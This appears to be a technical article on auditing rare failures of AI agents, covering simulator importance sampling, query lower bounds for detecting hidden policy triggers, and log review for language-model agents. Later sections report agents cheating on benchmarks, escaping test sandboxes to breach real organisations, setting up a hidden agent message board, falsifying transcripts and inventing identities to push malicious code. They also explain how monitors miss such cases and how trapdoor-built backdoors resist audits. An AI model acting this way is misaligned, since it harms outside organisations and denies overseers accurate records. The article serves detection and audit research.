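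They could check their estimates against 5 million random trials for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. If an agent fails only once in a billion trials, an auditor can't check the estimate this way and may not find out that it missed a type of failure.

### Steering a simulation towards a crash

Choosing how a simulated drive starts isn't always enough, because it can begin on an empty road and become dangerous a minute later when a pedestrian steps out. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) influence the random events throughout the trial.

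They treat the environment as an opponent whose actions are disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in the car's sensors. Each disturbance has a known natural probability in each situation. A second policy, called the proposal, learns to choose disturbances that lead to failures. A trial's weight is again a product over all its steps, here of each disturbance's natural probability π divided by its probability q under the proposal.

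The long product caused enormous variance when an auditor had to work with an old log, but here the tester can choose q to avoid this. The ideal proposal would produce only trials that end in failure, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every trial would then have the same weight, the failure probability itself, so one trial would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing the answer, but a learned proposal can approximate it.

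For simulators in which the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance, the ideal choice at each step is

q*(a | s) = π(a | s) × (failure probability after a in s) / (failure probability in s)

Suppose the probability of a crash from the current state is 0.1%. A pedestrian steps out 1% of the time, and 8% of those cases end in a crash. The ideal proposal makes the pedestrian step out in 0.01 × 0.08 / 0.001 = 80% of simulations, and each of those simulations has its weight multiplied by 0.01/0.8 = 1/80.

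Corso and colleagues train the proposal in two ways. The first method learns these failure probabilities and derives the proposal from them. The second runs whole trials and raises the probability of the disturbances that led to failures. Early trials rarely end in failure, so both methods at first rank the trials by a measure of danger and treat the most dangerous fraction as failures. As the proposal improves, they raise the threshold until only real failures count.

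This requires a measure of how close a trial came to failing, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no result, so they needed weaker agents. In an audit, a measure based on distance could steer the simulation towards near misses with pedestrians and never towards cases where the car illegally passes a school bus on an empty street.

A single proposal may also keep producing the same type of crash. Corso and colleagues therefore train several proposals and weight each trial by its natural probability divided by its average probability under all of them. If one of the proposals is the natural distribution itself, no weight can exceed the number of proposals. In experiments with a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright, their estimates were more accurate than those of several other methods, but a pendulum has far fewer ways to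 fail than a car in city traffic.

### One start in ten thousand

A small example shows how much these methods can save and what they leave out. Suppose one start in 10,000 is hazardous and the agent fails in a tenth of those, while ordinary starts are always safe. The failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. Corso and colleagues give the number of independent trials needed to estimate a probability μ with a relative error of ε as

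N = (1 − μ) / (μ ε²)

Plain sampling needs about 10 million trials to reach a relative error of 10%. About 1,000 of those trials would have hazardous starts, and about 100 of those 1,000 would end in failure. The remaining 9,999,000 trials would all succeed.

If the tester runs only hazardous starts, μ is 0.1 and the formula gives 900 trials, of which about 90 fail. Multiplying the share of trials that fail by 0.0001 gives the overall probability with the same 10% error. This reduces the number of trials by a factor of about 11,000.

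Now suppose the agent also fails in one ordinary start in 100,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure probability doubles to about two in 100,000, but the estimate from the 900 hazardous trials is still one in 100,000, with the same 10% error. Nothing in those trials indicates that half of the failures are missing.

Adding ordinary starts solves the problem only if the tester runs a great many of them. If the tester runs 1,000 of each kind and weights them correctly, there is a 99% chance that no ordinary start fails, in which case the estimate is again half the true value. In the other 1% of cases, one failure in an ordinary start raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, which is 50 times too high.

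To show with 95% confidence that ordinary starts add no more than a tenth to the known failure probability, the tester must run about 3 million of them without a failure. The whole audit then takes about 3 million trials instead of 10 million, a reduction of only about threefold. The 900 trials are enough only if the tester has another reason to believe that the ordinary starts are safe.

The calculation also depends on the natural frequency of hazardous starts, which has to be estimated from the log because the simulator can't supply it. If one start in 5,000 is hazardous instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the true failure probability is twice the estimate, however many simulations the tester runs. Estimating the frequency to within 10% takes about a million independent starts, of which about 100 are hazardous. The errors from the log and the simulations combine to about 14%. Reducing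 the combined error to 10% takes about 2 million logged starts and 1,800 simulations.

This is still a good division of labour, because the logs don't need to contain any failures, only a record of how often the hazard occurs. For the school buses, a simulator could estimate how often a car moves off too early, and the logs could show how often cars meet a stopped bus. Those logs would have to come from term time in the cities where the cars will drive, since a log from July contains few school buses.

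## A thousand identical branches: how many queries an audit can need

The predictor that guided the search for driving failures learned from weaker versions of the same agent, so it could only find failures that resembled earlier ones. But an agent may behave unusually in only one situation, with nothing to indicate which one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) construct such a task in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* and calculate how many queries an auditor would need.

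The auditor here uses queries instead of a log. In each query, the auditor picks a state, runs the policy's software on it and gets back the probability of each action. The agent doesn't have to move, so a query does no damage and can cover situations the agent rarely meets.

### The hidden branch

The agent starts at a root, and the environment sends it down one of M equally likely branches. Each branch is a corridor of 16M states leading to a final state that the agent never leaves. In every state the agent can take action 0 or 1, but its choice affects neither its next state nor its reward, which is always 1.

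There are M candidate policies. Policy i takes action 1 throughout branch i and action 0 on all other branches. The auditor knows this list and has to find out which policy the operator deployed. A robot that serves 1,000 aisles and leaves the safety gate open in one of them would fit this pattern if neither its recorded state nor its reward depends on the gate.

All M policies earn the same reward and spend the same share of time in every state. They differ only in state-action occupancy, and the difference is small. With 1,000 branches and Shihab and colleagues' discount factor of 1 − 1/16,000, each branch has a discounted occupancy of about 0.063%.

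### Why n queries succeed with probability (n + 1)/M

Suppose that each policy is equally likely at the start and the auditor can make n queries, where n is less than M.

1. A query on a branch returns action 1 if the branch is the special one and action 0 if it isn't. A second query on the same branch adds nothing, so the auditor should query n different branches.
2. Until a query returns action 1, every answer is the same whichever policy is running. The answers therefore can't help the auditor decide where to look next, and choosing all n branches in advance works just as well.
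3. The special branch is among those n with probability n/M, and in that case the auditor identifies the policy.
4. Otherwise M − n branches remain, all equally likely, and the auditor's best guess is right with probability 1/(M − n).

Adding the two cases gives

P(correct) = n/M + [(M − n)/M] × [1/(M − n)] = (n + 1)/M

An auditor who chooses branches at random does no better on average, because every order of branches has the same limit. With 1,000 branches, 100 queries give the auditor about a 10% chance of identifying the policy. A 90% chance takes 899 queries, and certainty takes 999.

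*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) made the same argument with an adversary who answers "no" to every question for as long as at least two candidates remain. Each answer eliminates at most one candidate, so M candidates can require M − 1 questions. Shihab and colleagues extend the bound to queries that can separate up to b candidates from the rest. The probability of success after n queries is then at most (nb + 1)/M, so with b = 10, an auditor of 1,000 policies needs at least 90 queries for a 90% chance of success.

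Checking a claim about which branch is special is much easier than finding that branch. If the operator says it is number 417, and the auditor knows there is only one special branch, a single query is enough to check the claim.

### Queries compared with a log

A log of this agent would show one randomly chosen branch per run. The probability that the special branch appears at least once in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 runs, but only 950 queries. The auditor needs fewer queries than runs because queries never have to repeat a branch, while 1,000 runs visit only about 632 different branches.

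The gap is far larger if the agent rarely enters the special branch. If it does so once in a million runs, the auditor needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, but still only 950 queries, because the number of queries depends on how many places the auditor has to check, not on how often the agent goes there.

To use queries, the auditor has to know which states to ask about. With a log, the auditor can at least estimate how much has been missed. After 1,000 runs, the auditor can use the Good–Turing method to correctly estimate that about 37% of future runs will take a branch not yet in the log.

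### What "exponentially hard" means

A computer can make 999 queries in moments, so the construction is a serious obstacle only when M is very large. In one of Angluin's examples, the hidden item is a string of n binary digits, which gives 2^n candidates. If a situation consists of 60 yes-or-no features and the agent misbehaves in exactly one combination, identifying that combination with 90% probability takes about 10¹⁸ queries. At a million queries per second, that would take roughly 33,000 years.

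The word "exponentially" in the title of Shihab and colleagues' paper refers to a measure they call occupancy Rashomon capacity. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the many different models that can fit the same data equally well. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of groups needed to cover the occupancies of all policies under consideration whose reward is close to the best possible. Every occupancy in a group must be within 1 − γ of the group's centre, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares.

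In the hidden-branch task, any two policies are too far apart to share a group, so M policies need M groups and the capacity is log₂ M, or about 10 bits for 1,000 branches. Each additional bit doubles both the number of branches and the number of queries. The number of queries therefore grows exponentially with the capacity but only in proportion to the number of candidates.

The number of queries also depends on the required precision. With 1,000 branches, the auditor has to get the occupancy right to within 1/16,000, or about 0.006%. An auditor who could accept an error of 0.1% wouldn't need any queries, because they could report that the agent always takes action 0 and be off by 0.063% whichever policy was running. But a small average error isn't good enough if action 1 on the special branch can kill someone. Angluin found the same contrast between exact and approximate identification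 for binary strings. Exact identification can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the length of the string, while approximate identification from random examples needs a number that grows only in proportion to the length.

### When each answer is a single random action

Many policies choose actions at random, and an auditor may see only one sampled action per query instead of the probabilities. Suppose there are M possible trigger states. At an ordinary trigger the policy draws its action from a distribution p₀, and at the abnormal one, if there is one, it draws from p₁. The auditor wants to know whether an abnormal trigger exists. The information in one sample is

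β = Σ p₀(a) ln(p₀(a) / p₁(a)), with the sum over all actions a

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when the two distributions are similar. The auditor doesn't know where the abnormal trigger is and has to spread n samples over M places, so each place gets n/M samples on average. The total information about a randomly placed trigger is then at most nβ/M. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of a miss add up to at least

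1 − √(nβ / (2M))

Keeping this sum to one third or less requires at least 8M/(9β) samples. The number of samples needed therefore grows in proportion to M divided by the information in one sample.

An audit needs more samples when the signal is weaker. For 1,024 triggers, Shihab and colleagues give a scale of about 2.6 million samples, ignoring constant factors, if the abnormal trigger raises the probability of an action from 50% to 52%. If it raises the probability to 58%, a shift four times as large, the scale falls to 160,000, a sixteenth as many.

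These figures are lower limits, and a simple detector that tests every trigger and flags the most unusual one may need more. Shihab and colleagues cautiously allow 89 million samples for the 52% case, partly because a detector that makes many comparisons has to guard against false alarms. Some of those extra samples may be unnecessary. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) studies a gambler who tries n slot machines to find one whose average payout is within ε of the best. The gambler needs on the order of (n/ε²) × log(1/δ) trials, where δ is the permitted probability of error. The number of machines enters only through the factor n, and a strategy from earlier work achieves this bound.

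Shihab and colleagues also apply their formula to trained agents. For a simulated robot that navigates a maze, they measured how much its actions vary naturally and then added an artificial shift at one of 160 candidate locations. The formula gives a scale of 8,000 samples when the shift is a fifth of the natural standard deviation, and 320 when it is a full standard deviation. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the trigger replaces the agent's usual action with a different one. With 1,000 candidate screens, the formula gives only 278 samples. This is too low, because even with noise-free answers the auditor would have to check 667 screens to keep the sum of the two error probabilities to a third. When a single sample is this informative, counting the screens that must be checked gives a better bound.

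### Many policies, few queries

Having many equally good policies doesn't by itself make an audit hard. As a control, Shihab and colleagues use a square grid in which the agent travels between opposite corners and earns a reward only on arrival. Every shortest path is optimal, and the number of shortest paths grows exponentially with the width of the grid. The auditor queries the starting square, moves in the direction given by the policy, and repeats this at each new square until it reaches the goal.

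| Task | Optimal policies or paths | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hidden branches | 16 | 14 for 90% success |
| 128 hidden branches | 128 | 115 for 90% success |
| 1,024 hidden branches | 1,024 | 921 for 90% success |
| 4 × 4 grid | 20 | 6 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 252 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 3,432 | 14 |

A hidden-branch task with 3,432 branches would take 3,088 queries for 90% success. The grid takes only 14 because each answer can rule out many paths. At the starting square, half of the shortest paths go right and half go down, so the first answer rules out half of them.

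Shihab and colleagues also describe a "trigger room" task, in which a corridor leads to one of M rooms and the policy acts differently in one of them. This task takes exactly as many queries to audit as the hidden-branch task. All of these results are calculations from the task definitions, so they illustrate the theorem but aren't independent evidence about real agents.

Evidence from trained policies suggests that one training process may produce only a few behaviours. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They had an exact model of the environment, so they could query each network in every state it could reach and build its complete table of transitions. An auditor with such a table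 can solve the flow equation for the exact occupancy of every state, even those too rare to appear in a log. The 100 networks had only ten different behaviours, and 82 of them behaved identically.

The agreement held only for the task Gross and colleagues had checked. They took five of the identical policies and increased the number of jobs. With seven jobs, two of the five never completed the task, one completed it 18% of the time, one 94%, and one always. The extra jobs led to states that the taxi could not reach before, so the earlier queries had not covered them.

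### How artificial the construction is

The hidden-branch result requires each query to reveal very little. Queries to real policies often reveal more, because a neural network that has learned to do something odd in one aisle will probably do something similar in aisles that look alike. A failure predictor learns from such similarities. The worst case is more plausible when someone plants a trigger on purpose, and Shihab and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers built such backdoors into reinforcement learning agents.

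The unusual action also has no consequences within the task. If leaving a gate open changed what happened next, the auditor might notice the effect in later states. If action 1 did the same damage on every branch, all M policies would have the same expected harm, which the auditor could calculate without any queries. The auditor needs to search if the damage depends on the branch, the operator wants to fix the fault, or the auditor isn't sure that a special branch exists.

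### Lists of candidates and trusted references

Shihab and colleagues show that an auditor can identify a policy quickly with a list of candidates and a small set of states, provided that any two candidates act differently in at least one of those states. The auditor then needs one query per state in the set. If an operator has released four versions of its software and they all act differently at one crossing, one query there identifies the version. Ten states with two possible actions each can distinguish at most 1,024 policies.

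In Shihab and colleagues' construction, the auditor has the full list of candidates from the start and still needs 899 queries for 90% success. This conflicts with their statement that the difficulty lies in finding the candidates rather than in telling them apart. The extended teaching dimension, which *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) attributes to Hegedűs, is a general measure of how hard it is to tell candidates apart. It is the smallest number k such that, for any pattern of answers, some set of at most k questions leaves no more than one candidate. For 1,000 hidden branches it is 999, because an auditor who keeps getting action 0 has to rule out all branches but one.

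An operator with a trusted reference policy can reduce the number of near-optimal policies by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every departure from the reference's occupancy. On the 6 × 6 grid, with a tolerance of 0.01, a penalty weight of 0.02 reduces the 252 optimal paths to 16, and a weight of 0.1 leaves only the reference. The hidden-branch policies are much closer together, so with 1,000 branches and the same tolerance, the weight would have to be about 8 to leave only the reference.

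Someone has to audit the reference first, and the auditor still has to check that the deployed policy stayed close to it, which a log can help with. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) gives a test for whether one long trajectory comes from a known reference chain or from a chain that differs from it by at least a chosen amount. The required trajectory length depends on that amount and on the reference chain, but not on the unknown chain. To use this test on the hidden branches, the auditor would have to include the action in the state, because all the policies produce the same sequences of positions.

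### Access to the policy's internals

An auditor who can inspect the policy's code may be able to ask whether the policy ever takes action 1 and, if so, where. One answer would reveal the special branch. Angluin shows that if the auditor can propose any behaviour and receive a counterexample whenever the proposal is wrong, about log₂ N questions are enough for any list of N candidates. For 1,000 candidates, that is at most ten questions.

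However, somebody has to produce the counterexample. This is easy if the code contains the branch number in plain text. In a neural network, that information is spread over many weights, and finding an input that triggers the unusual action may take as long as the search the auditor was trying to avoid.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers triggers built with trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. An adversary could write a policy that checks for its trigger with such a function. An auditor who read the code could then see that a trigger exists and test any given state, but couldn't work out which state sets it off.

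## Language-model agents: finding rare incidents in very large logs

The auditor of the hidden branches knew that there were 1,000 of them and could query each one. Nobody can list all the possible states of a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. The model reads everything in its current session, writes some text or calls a tool, reads the result and continues, sometimes for thousands of steps. Companies record huge numbers of these runs, so an auditor has to search the logs for a dangerous run that they may well contain.

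### When every state is new

The model's next step can depend on any word in the session, so the Markov assumption holds only if the state is the whole transcript up to that point. Long transcripts almost never repeat. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note that even GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), can produce roughly 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

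Almost every state in the log appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is about 100%. This estimate is correct, because the next transcript will also be new, but it is the same for a harmless agent and a dangerous one.

Auditors group similar steps in a log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into the agent's inputs (such as instructions and available tools), its execution (the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results) and its outputs (the final answer and how it was graded). The simplest way to group steps is by tool, but then "ran a command" covers both listing files and deleting them. Using a second language model to summarise the purpose of each action allows finer groups.

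As with the purchasing log, the estimate depends on how the actions are grouped. Suppose 10,000 actions fall into 300 groups, 50 of which contain a single action. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is then 0.5%. If the summaries also mention file names, nearly every group may contain one action, and the estimate goes back to almost 100%.

Actions in the same run also tend to resemble each other. Suppose one run contains 200 attempts at the same break-in and no other run contains any. If the auditor leaves out one action at a time, every attempt counts as already seen because the other 199 remain. If the auditor leaves out the whole run, all 200 count as new, which adds 2% to the estimate. WingIt handles a slow chain the same way, except that it leaves out a window instead of a run.

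The share of runs with at least one incident is usually more useful than the share of actions that are incidents. Final results are a poor guide to how many runs contain incidents. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent can fail a task by making a small syntax error or by deleting an entire branch of the code, and both failures get the same pass-or-fail score.

### Judging an action without its history

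Grouping actions by what they do ignores what happened before them. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but earlier steps make it a breach of company policy in only one. For example, sending a draft advertising campaign to an outside marketing platform is a breach if earlier steps added internal pricing information to the draft.

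A language model given only the final action and the policy detected 9% of the breaches. It detected 96% when it also received the earlier steps and the relevant records, and had to work out facts such as approvals and data sensitivity before judging. It also accepted 94% of the harmless counterparts. The same changes raised the detection rate by 79 to 85 percentage points when four other language models were used as the judge.

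Reading the earlier steps isn't enough. A rule-based check that read them without working out these facts left 92% of the breaches in place, and GuardAgent, the best safeguard in the comparison, left 39%.

The 9% is low partly because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no single action reveals the breach, so it doesn't measure what share of real violations are of this kind. Their four-week audit of a working marketing agent is better evidence on that. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of its workflows had an outcome that broke policy. But of the workflows that the audit classed as risky, 61% ended in an action that would break policy. Considering the history raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points. Some of these breaches had not yet caused any harm, for example because a draft with restricted information had not yet been sent.

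### Comparing groups of actions

Even with the full history, a judge may lack a description of what counts as a problem. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix software faults. Some agents copied the correct fix from the project's version history instead of working it out. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the issue.

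Hodoscope is a tool that helps a person find problems nobody has described yet. It looks for behaviour that is more common in one group of runs than in others, such as runs by different models on the same tasks:

1. Split each run into actions. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out details such as file names.
2. Convert each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and use these to place it as a point on a two-dimensional map.
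3. Estimate how densely each group's points cover each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
4. Give the reviewer actions from areas where the difference is large, spreading the choices across the map.

The third step compares two occupancies, with areas of the map in place of states. Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on three sets of logs in which they could identify cheating by fixed rules. The table gives the average number of actions a reviewer reads up to and including the first confirmed problem, with the share of the group's actions in brackets:

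| Test | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (rewriting deleted code) | 1 (0.11%) | 6 (0.62%) |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks that can be passed only by cheating) | 4 (0.01%) | 91 (0.34%) |
| SWE-bench (fixing software faults) | 3 (0.08%) | 29 (0.72%) |

The Commit0 problem was previously unknown. Agents could recover the deleted code from the version history, which inflated the scores of at least five models. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

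Both the summaries and the comparison between groups contributed to these results. Removing the comparison raised the number of actions the reviewer needed from 4 to 62 on ImpossibleBench, and removing the summaries raised it from 3 to 31 on SWE-bench.

However, none of these problems was rare. When actions are read in random order, the average number read before finding a problem is about one divided by the problem's share of all actions, so finding it after 91 actions implies a share of about 1.1%. A problem that occurs once in a million actions may leave a single point on the map, with no dense area around it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The method can also miss behaviour that is equally common in every group, because it cancels out in the subtraction.

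The actions that Hodoscope selects can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, because the tool is designed to favour unusual ones. Once reviewers know what the problem looks like, though, they can use a simple rule to count it across the whole log. On SWE-bench, 79 of 4,006 actions, or 2.0%, consulted the version history.

The reviewer can also add examples of the problem to an automatic monitor's instructions, but this may cause the monitor to detect less. Six examples from ImpossibleBench helped two weaker models detect cheating, but with false alarms fixed at 5%, a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, detected 58% of cheating with the examples, down from 86% without them.

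### Reading a sample or monitoring every run

Suppose a log contains a million runs, ten of them bad, and a reviewer reads a random 1%. Each bad run has a 99% chance of being outside the sample, so the reviewer misses all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 259,000 runs.

A program can check every run and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. If it flags 0.1% of harmless runs, the person gets about 1,000 false alarms. If it also catches nine of the ten bad runs, one alarm in 112 is real. Reading all the alarms takes about a tenth of the work of the random review, which finds 0.1 bad runs on average.

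This advantage depends on the false-alarm rate:

| Method | Runs a person reads | Bad runs found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Monitor with 0.1% false alarms and 90% detection | 1,009 | 9 |
| Monitor with 6% false alarms and 96% detection | 60,009 | 9.6 |

The last row uses the detection and false-alarm rates of the judge in *LatentRiskBench*. Only one alarm in 6,250 would be real here, although such a judge looks accurate when half of the cases are bad. The auditor also has to check whether the false-alarm rate applies to runs or to single actions. If the rate is 0.1% per action and each run has 50 independent checks, almost 5% of harmless runs would trigger a false alarm.

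For events that a person can easily confirm, such as the deletion of a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the search mainly to avoid missing cases, since a person can rule out the false alarms. The computing cost can also be acceptable. Cong and colleagues estimate that their audit costs $0.0028 per action, which comes to $140,000 for a million runs of 50 actions each.

The share of bad runs that the monitor catches is harder to establish, because its alerts don't show what it missed. AiNews reports that OpenAI used a language model to review tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but this comparison leaves out problems that both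 missed.

Random review is still useful for estimating how many bad runs a monitor misses. If a person reads 10,000 randomly chosen runs that the monitor did not flag and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of all unflagged runs are bad, or 300 in a million. An auditor can also plant known bad runs in the log. If the monitor catches all 50 planted runs, the same rule gives 95% confidence that it misses at most 6% of runs like them, but it may still miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

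### How three incidents in 2026 came to light

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

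Anthropic found the three incidents by searching old transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified all three by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs, and the incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

A review of a random 1% of runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all six. Four of the six affected the same organisation, and the other two incidents happened in one run each, so finding all three incidents with 95% probability would have required reading more than 97% of the runs. Anthropic found them quickly because it searched the whole log and knew what to look for, but the evidence had already been in its transcripts for about three months.

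In OpenAI's own incident, its models escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In OpenAI's timeline, the first sign came on 12 May, when an agent left a note in an internal software service to ask other agents for a missing file. According to CyberScoop, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own the next day, which turned the service into a message board.

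People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the board or its significance. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the message board and decided that the test could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

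In this case the monitoring tool worked, but people misjudged what it had found. A note asking for a missing file looks harmless on its own, as do the final actions in *LatentRiskBench*. An auditor estimating how many incidents a company will catch has to account for such misjudgments. If a monitor flags 90% of bad runs and staff recognise half of those as serious, the company acts on only 45%.

The transcripts may also be unreliable. Redwood Research, which examined the same incident, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Records that the agent can't edit, such as network traffic, provide an independent check.

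Network traffic exposed the third case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running seven models on simulated networks with internet access. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, then searched all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, the first on 25 July. In the most serious of these, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

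Ten runs in 122 is 8%. The 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained line of activity. The effective sample size is therefore smaller than 122, and an interval that accounted for this would be wider.

The rate also varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, making up 21% of that model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, or 3%. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7% for that group.

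These figures don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the models in the Hugging Face incident also ran without the safeguards it uses in its products.

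### Iterative Unalignment: measuring one failure in a billion

A failure rate of 8% shows up in a hundred runs, but a rate of one in a billion takes about 100 billion runs to estimate with a relative error of 10%. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, needs far fewer. It estimates

μ = probability that the model's output contains a specified failure, given a fixed prompt

The output varies because the model samples each token at random. The method samples outputs from an altered copy of the model in which the failure is much more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. Testers of simulated cars change the probabilities of traffic disturbances in the same way, but this method changes the agent's own probabilities. Each failed output y again has the weight p(y)/q(y), and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N, the total number of sampled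 outputs.

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model writes exactly the output y, and q(y) is the probability that the altered copy does. An auditor who has both models can compute each probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the output's tokens.

Yang and colleagues create the copy by adjusting the original model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They train it to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The variance of the estimate, divided by μ², shows why both parts are necessary:

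relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the copy's outputs that contain the failure. D is a chi-squared divergence that measures how much the copy changes the relative frequency of the different ways to fail. D is zero if every way to fail becomes more common by the same factor. With r = 0.5 and D = 0, 100 outputs give a relative error of 10%, however rare the failure is in the original. If D is 9 instead, the same accuracy takes 1,900 outputs.

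The auditor can't measure D reliably, because the copy may almost never produce some kinds of failure. The estimate is then usually too low and occasionally far too high, as it is when a tester of simulated cars rarely selects a dangerous condition. If the failures in the sample all have similar weights, the auditor can't tell from the sample that other kinds are missing.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. Most events consisted of a particular token appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens. For these, they did not need the token to appear to calculate accurate reference values. They generated ordinary texts and added up the model's probability of generating the token next at each position before it had appeared. For the rarest events, with probabilities of about one in a billion,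 the reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, Iterative Unalignment was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With GPT-2 Small and 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference on average, a factor of about 16. These estimates are imprecise, but they can distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a million.

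The tests are weaker evidence about dangerous failures, because they looked for the appearance of one token, which is easy to define and train for. For a complicated failure, the training signal can be broader than the failure. But if the signal leaves out an important way to fail, the penalty can't add it back. A failure that involves many steps also has no simple reference value, so an auditor couldn't check the estimate in the same way.

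### ALE: working back from a model that fails often

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, address a related problem, in which a developer trains a model to avoid a failure and wants to know how often it still happens. In their main example, the model writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails if the comparison's running time can leak information about them. The versions before and after training typically show no failures in 2,000 runs each. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.15% for both rates, but the developer can't tell whether the training helped.

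ALE places both versions on a numbered line, with the trained version at −1 and the earlier one at 0. Models further along the line fail more often, and their token probabilities follow from those of the two versions. The method then has three steps:

1. Sample outputs at several points on the line and measure how far their distribution has moved from the earlier version's. This helps to find a point where failures are common but the rate has not yet levelled off, and nobody has to label the outputs.
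2. Draw 1,024 new outputs at that point and use a fixed test to count the failures.
3. From the token probabilities of the failed outputs, calculate how quickly the failure rate changes along the line, and extrapolate back to both versions.

The extrapolation formula is

P(b) = P(a) × exp((b − a) × slope)

where a is the point with the labelled outputs and b is the version of interest. The slope is that of the logarithm of the failure rate. It equals the average slope of the log-probabilities of the failed outputs, because the failure rate is the sum of their probabilities.

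Suppose the agent can fail in only two ways. At point 4.5, the first has a probability of 9% and a slope of 1, and the second has a probability of 3% and a slope of 3. Three quarters of the failures are of the first kind, so the average slope is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The trained version, at −1, is 5.5 units away, so its estimated failure rate is 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about three in 100,000.

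This estimate is correct only if the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. If each kind of failure keeps its own slope, the second kind becomes negligible long before −1, while the first declines much more slowly. The true rate is then about 37 in 100,000, twelve times the estimate.

Importance sampling on the same outputs would avoid this error, because the sample contains both kinds of failure. ALE therefore reports an importance-sampling estimate as a cross-check, but that estimate can't account for kinds of failure missing from the sample.

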